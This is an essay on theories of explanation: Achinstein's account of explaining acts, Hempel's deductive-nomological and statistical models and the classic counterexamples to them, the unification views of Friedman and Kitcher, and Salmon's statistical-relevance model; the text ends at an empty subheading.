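# What counts as an explanation: Achinstein's theory, its rivals, and explanations of machine-learning models

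## What a theory of explanation has to settle

To explain something is, roughly, to make it understandable, and an explanation is what a person offers to do that, such as an account of why a bridge collapsed or why a gas expands when heated. For most of its history the subject belonged to the theory of causes, and one can read Aristotle's account of causation as a theory of explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* dates the idea that explanation needs its own analysis to the twentieth century, when philosophers of science were trying to say why theories of unobservable things such as atoms, fields and genes were so valuable. Modern discussion starts from a model that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, in which explaining an event means deriving a statement of it from laws of nature and the particular circumstances. Most later theories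 began as replies to this model.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote in 1906 that a physical theory is a system of mathematical propositions that represents experimental laws as simply and exactly as possible, and not an explanation. For him, explaining meant stripping away appearances to see the reality behind them, and he left that to metaphysics. Hempel rejected that sort of metaphysics but counted explanation among the chief aims of science, because by "explanation" he meant only an argument showing that the event was to be expected. The two men disagreed about physics less than their statements suggest, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some quarrels in this field are purely verbal because people use the word differently. It therefore helps to distinguish the several things that people call an explanation.

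### The act and its product

The word "explanation" can refer to something a person does, as in "Her explanation took an hour", or to the product of that act, as in "Her explanation is in every textbook". Philosophers call the first an explaining act. It has a speaker, a date and usually an audience, and it can be patient or rambling. The product has none of these features, but it can be true or false, and other people can repeat, print or refute it long afterward.

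Many English nouns have this double use. *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Oxford philosopher of language, notes that "statement" can mean the act of stating something or the thing stated. It adds that people call the act true only because what the speaker stated is true. *Reasons* (2014), a conference paper on explanation and argument, finds the same ambiguity in "justification".

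The product has two parts. The explanandum is what needs explaining, such as the length of a shadow. The explanans is what someone offers to explain it, such as the height of the pole that casts the shadow and the angle of the sun. Hempel and Oppenheim, who used both terms in 1948, applied them only to sentences, so their explanandum would be a sentence describing the shadow rather than the shadow itself. Later writers use the terms more loosely, and the difference seldom matters.

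Hempel and most of his successors studied explanation as a product. They asked what relation has to hold between an explanans and an explanandum, and left out the speaker and the audience. Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), starts with the act of explaining. He holds that nobody can say what the product is, or evaluate it, without referring to the act.

### Describing, justifying and predicting

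A bird guidebook can accurately describe a species' size, plumage and song, with good evidence for every line, without explaining how the species came to look and sing that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives this example and treats it as common ground among the main theories that a set of claims can be true and explain nothing. The theories disagree about what must be added, which for Hempel is a law and for others a cause.

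Justifying is harder to separate from explaining, because everyday English uses "explain" for both. Suppose a reporter asks a football referee to explain her decision to award a penalty. She will cite the handball and the rule, which are reasons for thinking the decision right. A psychologist might say instead that the home crowd was screaming for it. If the crowd did sway her, that explains the decision but doesn't justify it. If the handball and the rule were what moved her, the same reasons both explain and justify the decision. *Reasons* allows for such cases, and considers the view that justifying and explaining are different acts, even if they sometimes use the same reasons.

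Predicting an event is different from explaining it. A sailor who sees the barometer drop can forecast a storm and will usually be right. The reading is good evidence of a storm but doesn't explain it. If anything, the weather explains the reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against Hempel, whose model closely ties explaining an event to showing that it was to be expected, which a falling barometer does.

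### Three questions about any explanation

The lights in a house go out and someone asks why. "Because there is no light" is true, and it is no explanation. "A fuse has blown" is an explanation, and it remains one if it turns out that a tree has brought down the power line and the fuses are fine. It is then an incorrect explanation. People talk this way all the time: a detective can weigh four explanations of a death knowing that at most one of them is correct. Now suppose a physicist in the house works out from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, why no current is flowing in the wires. Her answer may be entirely correct. For the person holding the torch, who wants the lights back on, it is a bad explanation. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the physicist's answer to illustrate Achinstein's view that what someone wants an explanation for affects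 which answers will do.)

A theory of explanation has to settle three questions: what makes something an explanation at all, what makes it correct, and what makes it good for a given audience. An explanation is correct if the answer it gives to the question is true. It is good if it serves the purpose for which someone gives it. Correctness may not be enough for that, as in the physicist's case, and it isn't always necessary. A teacher who tells twelve-year-olds that electrons circle the nucleus like planets is telling them something false, but it may still be the best way to introduce them to the subject.

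Theorists often conflate these questions. Hempel required the sentences of the explanans to be true, which makes correctness part of being an explanation. He used the term "potential explanation" for an argument that has the right form whether or not its premises are true. He set aside usefulness to an audience as a practical matter that philosophical analysis could not decide. Bas van Fraassen analyses explanations as answers to why-questions. On his account, the questioner's interests determine what kind of answer is relevant, so the audience matters well before anyone judges whether an explanation is useful.

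Whatever depends on speakers and audiences is usually called "pragmatic". Achinstein opens *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* (1984) by complaining that people who call explanation pragmatic, himself included, have not always made clear what they mean, and that critics and defenders of the standard models may mean different things by the word. He defines the term and argues that judgements of the form "E is a good explanation of q" are pragmatic in a strong sense. More surprisingly, he argues that van Fraassen's theory is not really pragmatic.

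Keeping the questions separate helps critics avoid concluding that an explanation is false because its audience didn't understand it, or that it is merely a description because it is false.

### Why-questions, and the rest

People explain what a word means, how to bake a pie, and who the man in the photograph is, but most philosophical theories of explanation don't cover these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theories are, very roughly, about why things happen, whether particular events or general patterns. Examples of events are the extinction of the dinosaurs and a road accident that the police attribute to speeding and ice. An example of a pattern is that monopolies charge more and produce less than firms in a competitive market.

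Michael Friedman (1974) remarked that most of the philosophical literature on explanation deals with particular events, whereas his own example is a general regularity, that water turns to steam when heated. He explains it by saying that heated molecules gain enough energy to overcome the forces between them and fly apart into the air.

Critics since at least Michael Scriven in 1959 have faulted these models for covering only why-questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the models were never meant to capture every use of the word "explanation". That is partly right, since a theory of why-explanations does not fail because it leaves out other kinds. But the philosophers who built these models did not confine themselves to science either. They assumed that scientific explanations share a structure with at least some everyday ones, which is why the literature discusses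 both the orbits of planets and someone knocking over an inkwell. If they include everyday explanations like that one, they need some argument for excluding others, such as an explanation of what "inkwell" means.

Achinstein's theory covers questions that begin with who, what, when and where as well as why, and it extends to explaining what something means or how to do it. On his account, in all these cases one person is trying to make another understand something by answering a question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that with so many kinds of question, it becomes very hard to find any interesting property that an act of explaining must have in order to produce understanding. Someone who explains a word and someone who explains a flood may have little in common beyond the wish to be understood. Whether that is enough to base a theory on depends on how much Achinstein can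 derive from the notion of an explaining act.

### Doing something in saying something

He took the notion of such an act from J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words*, the published version of Austin's 1955 Harvard lectures. Suppose a man says "It is going to charge". Uttering words with a certain sense and reference is what Austin calls a locutionary act. A listener may know exactly what the words mean and still wonder whether the man was giving a warning or just making a remark. Warning is an illocutionary act, one that a speaker performs in saying something, as are promising, ordering and urging. If the words also frighten the listener, the man has performed a perlocutionary act, which means he has produced an effect by speaking. Persuading someone is another perlocutionary act. Austin's rough test is that a speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that" but can't alarm someone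 by saying "I alarm you that". The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a speaker has not warned anyone unless the audience hears the words and takes them in a certain sense. Austin listed "explain" as an illocutionary verb, alongside "illustrate" and "formulate", in a class of verbs that make plain how an utterance fits into an argument or conversation. On that classification, a teacher can explain the tides to a class that remains baffled, just as someone can urge a friend to stop smoking without persuading them.

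Achinstein, born in 1935, studied at Harvard, where a visit by Hempel in 1953–54 drew him to the philosophy of science. He heard Austin lecture at Oxford in 1959, before his long career at Johns Hopkins University. His article *What Is an Explanation?* (1977) and his 1983 book were part of a shift from formal logic, which Hempel's generation had relied on, to the study of how people use words.

Austin had argued for that turn on the grounds that ordinary words preserve distinctions many generations have found worth drawing, which philosophers in a hurry to reach a general theory tend to overlook. He thought the study of usage should come before theory but could not replace it. The standard objection, from Paul Grice, is that what people would or would not say depends partly on the demands of cooperative conversation. For example, nobody would normally say that a student "explained" gravity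 to a professor who already knew it all. This may show that explaining requires an audience that doesn't already know, or only that the student's explanation was pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Austin defends him because he did distinguish what is false or nonsensical from what is merely inappropriate to say, but anyone who argues from usage has to draw that line case by case.

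The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Achinstein and Hempel may not be talking about the same thing, because older theorists wanted the logic of explanation while Achinstein describes the process. If so, one could consistently accept both Hempel's account of the product and Achinstein's account of the act.

Achinstein cannot use that solution, because he holds that the product cannot be understood apart from the act. The sentence "There was ice on the road" gives his view some support. The police may use it to explain why a car hit a wall, the driver's lawyer may use it as an excuse, and a resident writing to the council may use it as a complaint. The words alone do not show which of these uses is an explanation. A defender of Hempel will reply that the sentence is incomplete, and that once the explanandum and whatever law connects ice to skidding are added, the result either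 explains the crash or does not, whoever says it and for whatever reason. The strength of this reply depends on the account of the connection between explanans and explanandum, and Hempel believed that logic could supply one.

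## Explanation as derivation from laws

Hempel meant the connection between the premises and the conclusion of a valid argument. He called an explanation of this form deductive-nomological, or D-N, where "nomological" means "having to do with laws".

### The conditions and a worked case

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, set four conditions on an explanation of this kind:

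- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains at least one general law, and the derivation needs it. Without the law the argument would be invalid.
- Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
- The sentences of the explanans are true.

The testability condition is strictly redundant, because anything that entails a statement about an observable event is already testable. Hempel and Oppenheim listed it because some explanations offered in the natural and social sciences fail it. They also considered requiring the explaining statements to be strongly supported by the evidence instead of true. They rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation in one century and stop being one in the next, when contrary evidence came in. People say instead that such an account was never correct.

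The condition about laws excludes arguments that are valid for trivial reasons. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel gives the example of deducing "The soap bubbles first expanded" from "The soap bubbles first expanded and then receded", which is valid but doesn't explain why the bubbles expanded.

One of his better examples is a piece of ice floating in a beaker of water. The water level stays the same as the ice melts, even though part of the ice starts out above the surface. The circumstances might be that the ice weighs 92 grams, the room is warm, and no water enters or leaves the beaker. The laws are that a floating body displaces its own weight of liquid (Archimedes' principle), that melting turns ice into water without changing its mass, and that a gram of water takes up about one cubic centimetre.

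By Archimedes' principle, the ice displaces 92 grams of water, which is 92 cubic centimetres. The ice has a volume of about 100 cubic centimetres, and the other 8 are above the surface. When the ice melts, it becomes 92 grams of water, which exactly fills the 92 cubic centimetres that the submerged part took up, so the level doesn't change. Without Archimedes' principle, the premises don't determine how much water the ice displaces, and the conclusion no longer follows.

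These premises also entail a much narrower law, that whenever ice floating in a glass of water at room temperature melts, the water level stays the same. Hempel allowed that this law alone could explain the case. But he thought science should look for broader laws, such as Archimedes' principle, which also applies to boats on water and marble on mercury.

Explanations of laws take the same form. Physicists explain Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion by deriving them from Newton's laws. Hempel had to relax the first condition a little here, because Newton's theory and Galileo's law are strictly inconsistent. In Newton's theory, a falling body's acceleration increases very slightly as it nears the ground, whereas in Galileo's law it is constant. Newton's theory therefore implies only that Galileo's law very nearly holds for short falls.

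### When the laws are statistical

John Jones has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers. The penicillin seems to explain the recovery, but it doesn't cure every such infection, so we can't deduce from the treatment that Jones would recover. Hempel introduced inductive-statistical (I-S) explanation for cases like this. In its simplest form, the explanans contains a law that things of kind F have a probability r of being G, and a statement that this particular thing is an F. Together they support the conclusion that it is G, and r measures how strong that support is, rather than the probability of the conclusion by itself.

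The argument explains its conclusion only if r is close to 1. Hempel declined to say how close, because any figure, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. On this account, one can explain why 10,000 tosses of a fair coin gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, since the probability of that is over 0.95, but not why a single toss came up heads.

I-S arguments with true premises can support contradictory conclusions. Suppose that 27 November in Stanford is warm and sunny, and that the probability of such weather on a November day there is 0.95. This high probability seems to explain the weather. But suppose also that the day before was cold and rainy, and that the probability of a warm, sunny day after a cold, rainy one is only 0.2. These premises are just as true, and they support the conclusion that the 27th would probably not be warm and sunny. Someone could therefore have "explained" the weather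 whether or not it was warm and sunny. D-N explanations don't have this problem, because true premises never entail contradictory conclusions.

Hempel answered with the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, if accepted knowledge puts the case in a narrower class with a different probability, the explanation has to use the narrower class. Anyone who knows about the rain on the 26th cannot explain the sunshine by citing November days in general. This removes the conflict, but it makes I-S explanation relative to what scientists accept at the time, so an acceptable explanation may become unacceptable when they learn more. That is awkward for Hempel, who had insisted on truth so that explanations would not go out of date with the evidence.

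### Explaining and predicting

In both forms, the argument shows that the event "was to be expected", in Hempel's words, and he held that this is how an explanation gives understanding. Wesley Salmon, a critic of the theory, later called this idea nomic expectability, meaning that laws make the event expectable.

The idea fits some cases very well. Gunners in Galileo's day knew from experience that a cannon fires furthest at an elevation of 45 degrees. Galileo derived this from his laws of motion, and one of the speakers in his dialogue remarks that understanding why it happens is worth far more than the gunners' testimony. In modern notation the range is (v²/g) sin 2θ, where v is the speed of the shot, g the acceleration of free fall and θ the elevation. The range is greatest at 45 degrees because sin 2θ is greatest there. The derivation also predicts that shots at 40 and 50 degrees should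 land at the same distance, since sin 2θ has the same value at both. Galileo pointed out that perhaps nobody had ever observed this.

Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in what people know first. People explain an event that has already happened by finding laws and circumstances from which it follows, whereas in prediction they start with the laws and circumstances and derive the event before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim considered an explanation incomplete if its premises, known in time, could not have been used to predict the event.

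In 1965 Hempel split this thesis into two claims. He still defended the first, that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, but left open the second, that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation.

Michael Scriven attacked Hempel's claim that an adequate explanation could also have served as a prediction. Paresis, a disease of the nervous system, occurs only in people who have had syphilis, but few people with syphilis get it. A doctor who knows only that a patient has syphilis should therefore predict that he won't develop paresis. Yet if he does, Scriven argued, the syphilis explains why. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain it, just as buying a ticket for the Irish sweepstakes doesn't explain why a man won, even though only ticket holders can win. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because doctors do give syphilis as the reason for paresis,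 and the ticket does explain why this man won and someone without a ticket didn't.

Scriven also described a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue. The collapse may be the engineers' only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it, so they can explain the collapse even though they could not have predicted it. Hempel replied that the thesis is conditional and requires only that they could have predicted the collapse if they had known how severe the fatigue was. He called explanations like this self-evidencing, and argued that they need not be circular. For example, astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the elements in its atmosphere, and the lines may be their only evidence that those elements are there. Hempel's reply succeeds, but the thesis it defends is about the form of arguments and has little to do with what anyone could predict in practice.

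The claim that predictions are potential explanations is harder to defend. Small whitish spots inside the cheeks, called Koplik spots, are an early sign of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots don't explain the fever any more than a falling barometer explains a storm. Hempel suggested that people may hesitate to call the spots an explanation because they doubt that a strict law connects the spots to the disease. Perhaps injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the disease. But even if fever followed the spots without exception, the spots would not explain it.

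Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, thinks such cases show conclusively that expecting something is different from understanding it. He adds that the idea of expecting something fits general regularities even less well. That water turns to steam when heated is a general fact, not an event on a particular date, so there is no occasion on which to expect it. Showing that a regularity "was to be expected" can only mean giving grounds for believing that it holds, and someone who asks why it holds usually believes that already.

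### The flagpole, the pills and the salt

If derivation from laws is enough for explanation, then any argument that meets the conditions should explain its conclusion. The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. Suppose that the pole is 12 metres high and the sun is 36.9 degrees above the horizon, an angle whose tangent is 0.75. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that just grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle. If h is the height of the pole, s the length of the shadow and θ the angle of the sun, then tan θ = h/s. So the shadow is

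s = h / tan θ = 12 / 0.75 = 16 metres long.

This is a D-N explanation of the length of the shadow, and a good one. But someone who knows the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun can turn the equation round:

h = s × tan θ = 16 × 0.75 = 12 metres.

The premises are again true, the law is the same, and the argument is still valid. But nobody thinks that the pole is 12 metres high because its shadow is 16 metres long. One can also deduce the angle of the sun from the two lengths, but the lengths don't explain where the sun is. Bas van Fraassen later told a story about a tower to show that a shadow can sometimes explain a height.

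Hempel knew about the problem and discussed it using a pendulum. A pendulum of length l takes 2π√(l/g) seconds to swing back and forth, or about two seconds if it is 100 centimetres long. He admitted that people regard the length as explaining the period and not the reverse, and thought this might be because one can change the length at will and thereby control the period. He then objected that one can also change the period at will, by changing the length. That is true as long as the pendulum stays where it is. But moving it to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, would raise its period to nearly five seconds without changing its length. Changing the length, however, always changes the period unless gravity changes too.

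Irrelevant premises cause a different kind of trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of Salmon's about a man, also called John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills:

- All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant.
- John Jones is a man who regularly takes birth control pills.
- So John Jones fails to become pregnant.

The premises are true and the argument is valid, and the conclusion doesn't follow without the general statement. But the pills are irrelevant to the outcome. In a similar example from Henry Kyburg, a witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this sample will dissolve. But the hexing makes no difference, since all salt dissolves in water. Salmon said that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations", which is a serious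 objection to a theory that treats explanations as arguments.

It is hard to see how a defender of the model could deny that "All hexed salt dissolves in water" is a law. The statement follows from the law that all salt dissolves, and Hempel counted narrow consequences of laws, such as his law about ice in a glass, as laws. A better defence is to require the broadest law available, but that adds a condition to the model and doesn't solve the flagpole problem, where the derivations in both directions use the same law.

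An obvious diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow but not vice versa, and that the pills and the hex don't cause the outcomes they are supposed to explain. Hempel could not simply adopt this diagnosis, because he wanted to analyse causation in terms of laws.

### Scriven's inkwell

Scriven also argued that an explanation needs no derivation. In his example, you reach for a dictionary, your knee hits the table, and an ink bottle tips over and ruins the carpet. If someone asks what happened to the carpet, telling them this is a complete explanation, even though it cites no law. You could not produce a law either, because any generalisation you tried, such as "If you knock a table hard enough, the ink will spill", would be too vague or would have exceptions. Knowing physics would not make you more certain of the explanation, which a caveman could give with the same confidence.

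Someone who says that a knee hitting the table *caused* the ink to spill is claiming more than that the knee hit the table, then the bottle tipped over, and then the ink ran onto the carpet. That description would be just as true if the bottle had happened to tip over for some other reason. According to Hempel, the causal statement adds that circumstances of this kind regularly lead to such a result, so that there is a law even if the speaker can't state it. He compared such a statement to a note that a treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as people narrow down the location.

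He did not find the caveman example convincing. If the caveman assumes that any opaque liquid will stain any cloth, his explanation rests on a false generalisation, since mercury is opaque but does not stain a rug. Skilled people can often identify a cause without knowing the law, just as an experienced gardener can judge the area of a circular bed without being able to define the area of a circle. This doesn't show that the definition is irrelevant to what the gardener is judging.

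This is a good reply to the charge that causal statements have nothing to do with laws. But if the speaker claims only that some law exists, the listener can't deduce anything about the ink, yet now understands why the carpet is ruined. So the understanding can't come from following a derivation that nobody has given. The reply also assumes that causation is just regularity, but the cases of the pills and the hexed salt are perfect regularities without the right causal connection.

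### Laws and accidents

All this assumes that one can tell a law from a generalisation that merely happens to be true. Hempel's example of such a generalisation is "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald". If it is true and Harry Smith is on the board, one can deduce that he is bald, but the deduction doesn't explain why he is bald. By contrast, the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure helps to explain why some oxygen expanded.

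Nelson Goodman had also noticed that laws, unlike accidental generalisations, support claims about what would have happened. The gas law supports the claim that this oxygen would have expanded if someone had heated it, but the generalisation about the board gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would have been bald if he had been a member. Hempel accepted this but couldn't use it to define laws, because for an empiricist like him, claims about what would have happened were at least as puzzling as laws. He could hardly define laws as the generalisations that explain things either, because he was using laws to define explanation.

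Hempel considered several other tests for whether a generalisation is a law. He rejected the requirement that a law have a great many instances. Astronomers could derive from celestial mechanics a statement about double stars whose two members have exactly equal mass, and it would be odd not to call it a law until they had found enough such pairs. He also rejected a ban on mentioning particular things, such as the Greenbury School Board, because Galileo's law mentions the Earth. Goodman had proposed that the words in a law must have a good record in earlier successful generalisations, but Hempel thought this would count too many statements as laws. He concluded that the problem was "highly recalcitrant" and left it unsolved.

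No account of what makes a generalisation a law has won general acceptance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular of the later proposals is David Lewis's, on which, roughly, laws are the generalisations in the simplest and most informative system of all the facts. The lack of an agreed account matters most outside physics. By Mendel's law of segregation, for example, each of an organism's two versions of a gene has an even chance of going into a given sperm or egg cell. Biologists constantly use this law in explanations, although it has known exceptions. Some philosophers say that it is not really a law and that explanations therefore don't need laws, while others say that it is one and that Hempel was right to require them. It is hard to see how this dispute could be settled without an agreed account of laws.

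### Friedman's fewer brute facts

One way to save the derivation view is to add whatever derivation lacks. Friedman looked for the missing element in how an explanation affects scientific knowledge as a whole.

He started from a difficulty that Hempel and Oppenheim had mentioned in a footnote. The conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law for gases entails Kepler's laws but doesn't explain them. The difficulty is to say how this derivation differs from deriving Kepler's laws from Newton's.

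The kinetic theory illustrates Friedman's answer. In this theory, a gas is a collection of moving molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From these laws, physicists can deduce that gases approximately obey the Boyle–Charles law, which connects pressure, volume and temperature. If that were all, Friedman says, they would only have replaced one brute fact with another. But the same laws also yield Graham's law of diffusion and, within limits, the heat capacities of gases, as well as Kepler's laws and Galileo's. People now have to accept one fact instead of many independent ones, and Friedman thinks scientific understanding consists in this reduction. It comes from the picture as a whole, so the most basic facts can be as strange as those of quantum mechanics.

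To make this precise, Friedman had to say what counts as one law, since anyone can turn four laws into one by writing "and" between them. On his account, one statement is acceptable independently of another if there can be enough evidence to accept the first but not the second. A law counts as one if it can't be split into two laws that are together equivalent to it and are each acceptable independently of it. "Boyle–Charles and Graham" can be split this way, so it counts as two.

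A law S explains the laws in the set of its independently acceptable consequences if adding S to that set reduces the count. For example, a set containing the laws of Boyle–Charles, Graham, Galileo and Kepler has a count of four. Adding the laws of mechanics, from which all four follow, reduces the count to one. If S is merely the conjunction of the Boyle–Charles and Graham laws, the count is two with or without S, so S explains neither law.

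Friedman's definition has trouble with mechanics, the case it is meant for. Suppose that physicists could have evidence for the law of gravitation that didn't suffice to establish the laws of motion. Then mechanics is a conjunction of laws that are already among its independently acceptable consequences, and adding the conjunction doesn't reduce their number. Friedman allows one part of a conjunction to do the explaining, so that adding an irrelevant law doesn't spoil a good explanation, but no single law of mechanics entails Kepler's laws. He also concedes that he has nothing very illuminating to say about independent acceptability, on which the count depends.

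A more general complaint, and an old one, is that science only exchanges one mystery for another. Friedman replies that the total number of mysteries goes down. In *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding* (2019), Shaffer uses the regress of explanations to argue against this reply and denies that reduction by itself produces understanding. Friedman's reply seems to need a further premise, that a world with fewer unexplained facts is better understood and not merely more briefly described.

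### Kitcher's patterns

Friedman dealt only with explanations of laws, so he had no answer to the flagpole problem. Philip Kitcher offered one in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). He observed that most of Hempel's successors kept some part of Hempel's approach. Kitcher kept derivation, but he counted types of argument where Friedman had counted laws.

An argument pattern has three parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary. The first is a schematic argument, in which letters replace some of the words, as in "Organisms with two copies of A develop P". The second is a set of filling instructions, for example that A must be a version of a gene and P a bodily trait. The third is a classification that identifies the premises and the conclusion and gives the rules of inference. Replacing A with the sickle-cell gene and P with sickle-cell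 anaemia produces one line of an ordinary genetic explanation, and the same pattern can be used with other genes and traits.

A pattern is more stringent the more it restricts the arguments that fit it. The philosopher Jeffrey Roland illustrates this with a pattern for explaining traits by common descent. An argument fits this pattern only if it has exactly four premises, with the name of a trait in one place and the names of groups of organisms in two others. Kitcher proposed that the best system of beliefs yields as many conclusions as possible from patterns that are as few and as stringent as possible. An argument explains its conclusion if it fits one of the patterns in that system. Kitcher gave no general rule for weighing a loss of stringency against a gain in conclusions, but thought the verdict would often be clear.

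Stringency is meant to exclude patterns like "p, therefore p", which yields any conclusion we want but is worthless because almost anything can replace p. It isn't clear that it does. We can list the conclusions of any respectable pattern, then use "p, therefore p" while allowing only sentences on that list to replace p. This restricted version yields the same conclusions as the respectable pattern and is at least as restrictive, but it derives each fact from itself.

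Kitcher has an ingenious argument that deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height. People ordinarily explain the size of a thing, whether a flagpole, a mountain, a star or an animal, by how it came into being and what has happened to it since. Call this the origin-and-development pattern. Deriving the height from the shadow uses a different pattern. If we add this shadow pattern to those we already have, we get one more pattern and no new conclusions, because origin and development already cover every size. If we replace the origin-and-development pattern with the shadow pattern, the number of patterns stays the same, but we lose conclusions, because many things have no shadow. Either way the system is less unified, which on Kitcher's account rules out the shadow pattern as an explanation.

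The same answer applies to the pills and the salt. A pattern that mentions hexing yields conclusions only about hexed salt, so we would need another pattern for the rest, whereas the ordinary pattern covers all salt. This improves on Hempel's account by giving a reason to exclude the irrelevant premise. The answer to the flagpole is less secure because it relies on some things having no shadows, and one could try to get round that by using the shadow a thing *would* cast if the sun shone on it.

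Eric Barnes objected in 1992 with a case in which neither direction of derivation covers more than the other. If we treat the solar system as closed, so that nothing outside affects it, we can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' positions next year from their present positions, velocities and masses, and the forces on them. We can also derive their present positions from the same information about next year. There are equally many derivations in each direction, and they use the same sort of premises, so the two patterns unify equally well. But we think that where the planets are now explains where they will be next year, and not the other way round.

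One response is that, in fundamental physics, explanations in both directions are equally good. Hempel had some sympathy with this. He described a beam of light that takes the quickest path from a point in one medium to a point in another, and suggested that where the beam later arrives might partly explain why it passes through some place along the way. He thought people were uneasy about this because of the notion that earlier events "bring about" later ones, which he found unclear.

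Kitcher can't respond in this way. He maintained that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation", meaning that people's judgements about causes come from their efforts to unify what they know. If so, unification should lead people to judge, as they ordinarily do, that the present positions of the planets cause the later ones. But unification gives no reason to prefer either set of positions as the cause, so people must have got the direction from cause to effect from somewhere else.

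## Explanation as information about causes

Causal theories of explanation start from the obvious diagnosis of the flagpole problem, that the pole causes its shadow and not the reverse. On this view, to explain an event is to give information about what caused it. Anyone who defends such a theory against Hempel or Kitcher has to say what causes are. Wesley Salmon worked on an account of causation for more than 25 years, and his first attempt used only probabilities.

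### Relevance instead of derivation

In Salmon's statistical-relevance model, which dates from 1971, an explanation is a collection of information about what makes a difference to the outcome. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

In words, B is more common or less common among the members of A that have C than in A as a whole. Taking birth control pills is relevant to pregnancy among women but not among men, whose probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills. So on this model, the pills are not part of any explanation of why John Jones isn't pregnant.

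Salmon also needed the idea of a homogeneous partition. A partition divides a population into groups so that each member belongs to exactly one. It is homogeneous for a given outcome if the probability of the outcome differs from group to group and no further factor would split any group into parts with different probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the model using one of Salmon's examples, quick recovery from a streptococcus infection. Suppose 1,000 people are infected. Half of them receive penicillin and have a strain it can kill, and 90 per cent of this group (450 people) recover quickly. The other 500 have a resistant strain, go untreated, or both, and only 20 per cent of them (100 people) recover quickly. The overall rate is 550 in 1,000, or 55 per cent. Belonging to the first group is relevant to quick recovery because that group's rate, 90 per cent, differs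 from the overall rate.

Suppose also that nothing else matters. Age makes no difference, for example, and treated patients with the resistant strain do no better than untreated ones. The two groups then form a homogeneous partition. If younger patients in the first group recovered quickly 95 per cent of the time and older ones 85 per cent, we would have to split that group by age.

Ann belongs to the first group and recovers quickly. The explanation of her recovery consists of three pieces of information:

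- The probability of quick recovery among all the patients is 0.55.
- It is 0.90 in the first group and 0.20 in the second.
- Ann belongs to the first group.

This is a list of facts, not an argument, and the outcome doesn't have to be probable. Carl belongs to the second group and also recovers quickly, as one in five of its members do. The same figures and his membership in that group explain his recovery, even though being in the group made it less likely.

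That sounds wrong. We would more naturally say that Carl recovered *despite* his resistant strain. Paul Humphreys later proposed a theory in which explanations take the form "this happened because of these causes, despite those". For example, a car left the road because it was going too fast, despite the driver's being alert. If investigators then find sand on the bend, they can add it to the causes without changing the rest, whereas on Salmon's model they would have to recalculate all the probabilities. They may still have to revise an explanation of Humphreys's kind. If they learn that the road was also icy, the sand would have helped the tyres grip, so they would have to move it from the "because" list to the "despite" list.

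### One set of facts, two outcomes

Ben also belongs to the first group, but he is one of the 50 who don't recover quickly. We explain his case as we explained Ann's, by citing the overall rate, the rates in the two groups, and the fact that he belongs to the first. So the same facts explain why Ann recovered quickly and why Ben did not.

Hempel's models don't allow the same premises to explain both an outcome and its opposite. According to Salmon's history of the debate, *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a cornerstone of earlier theories was the principle that circumstances which explain an outcome on one occasion can't explain its absence on another. Salmon rejected this principle, and notes that Achinstein did too.

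His reason was that some events seem to happen by pure chance. About half of the carbon-14 atoms in a sample decay within 5,730 years, and as far as physicists know, nothing distinguishes the atoms that decay from the ones that don't. Salmon argued that someone who understands a chance process understands its rare results as well as its common ones. So the circumstances explain both kinds of result or neither, and if they explain neither, science can't explain any particular event that depends on chance. Salmon found that hard to accept, partly because courts want to know why a particular heavy smoker got lung cancer.

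One possible objection is that this lets in explanations that fit whatever happens. A family may say that it was God's will if a sick relative dies, and say the same if she recovers. Salmon replied that the family's explanation fails because nobody has an independent way of finding out what God wills. Physicists do have independent evidence for the probabilities of radioactive decay. This answers the objection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why Ann recovered when Ben didn't, since the three facts are the same for both.

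Unlike Salmon, the philosopher John Watkins concluded that if a particular atom decayed by chance, nothing explains why it did, and physics explains only why it had a certain probability of decaying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same possibility and points out that we can deduce such a probability from quantum mechanics, so on this view we would not need a special model of statistical explanation.

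Unlike the decay of a carbon atom, a patient's outcome may depend on further factors that haven't been identified. Ben may have missed some doses or had a weak immune system. If so, the first group isn't homogeneous, and the three facts are an incomplete explanation of both outcomes. Salmon applied his model to juvenile delinquency as well as to atoms, but researchers who study delinquency generally don't attribute it to irreducible chance. Their equations usually include an error term for the factors they have left out. Salmon's argument that the same facts can explain opposite outcomes works only when there are no further relevant factors to find.

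### Necessary, expected, or part of a pattern

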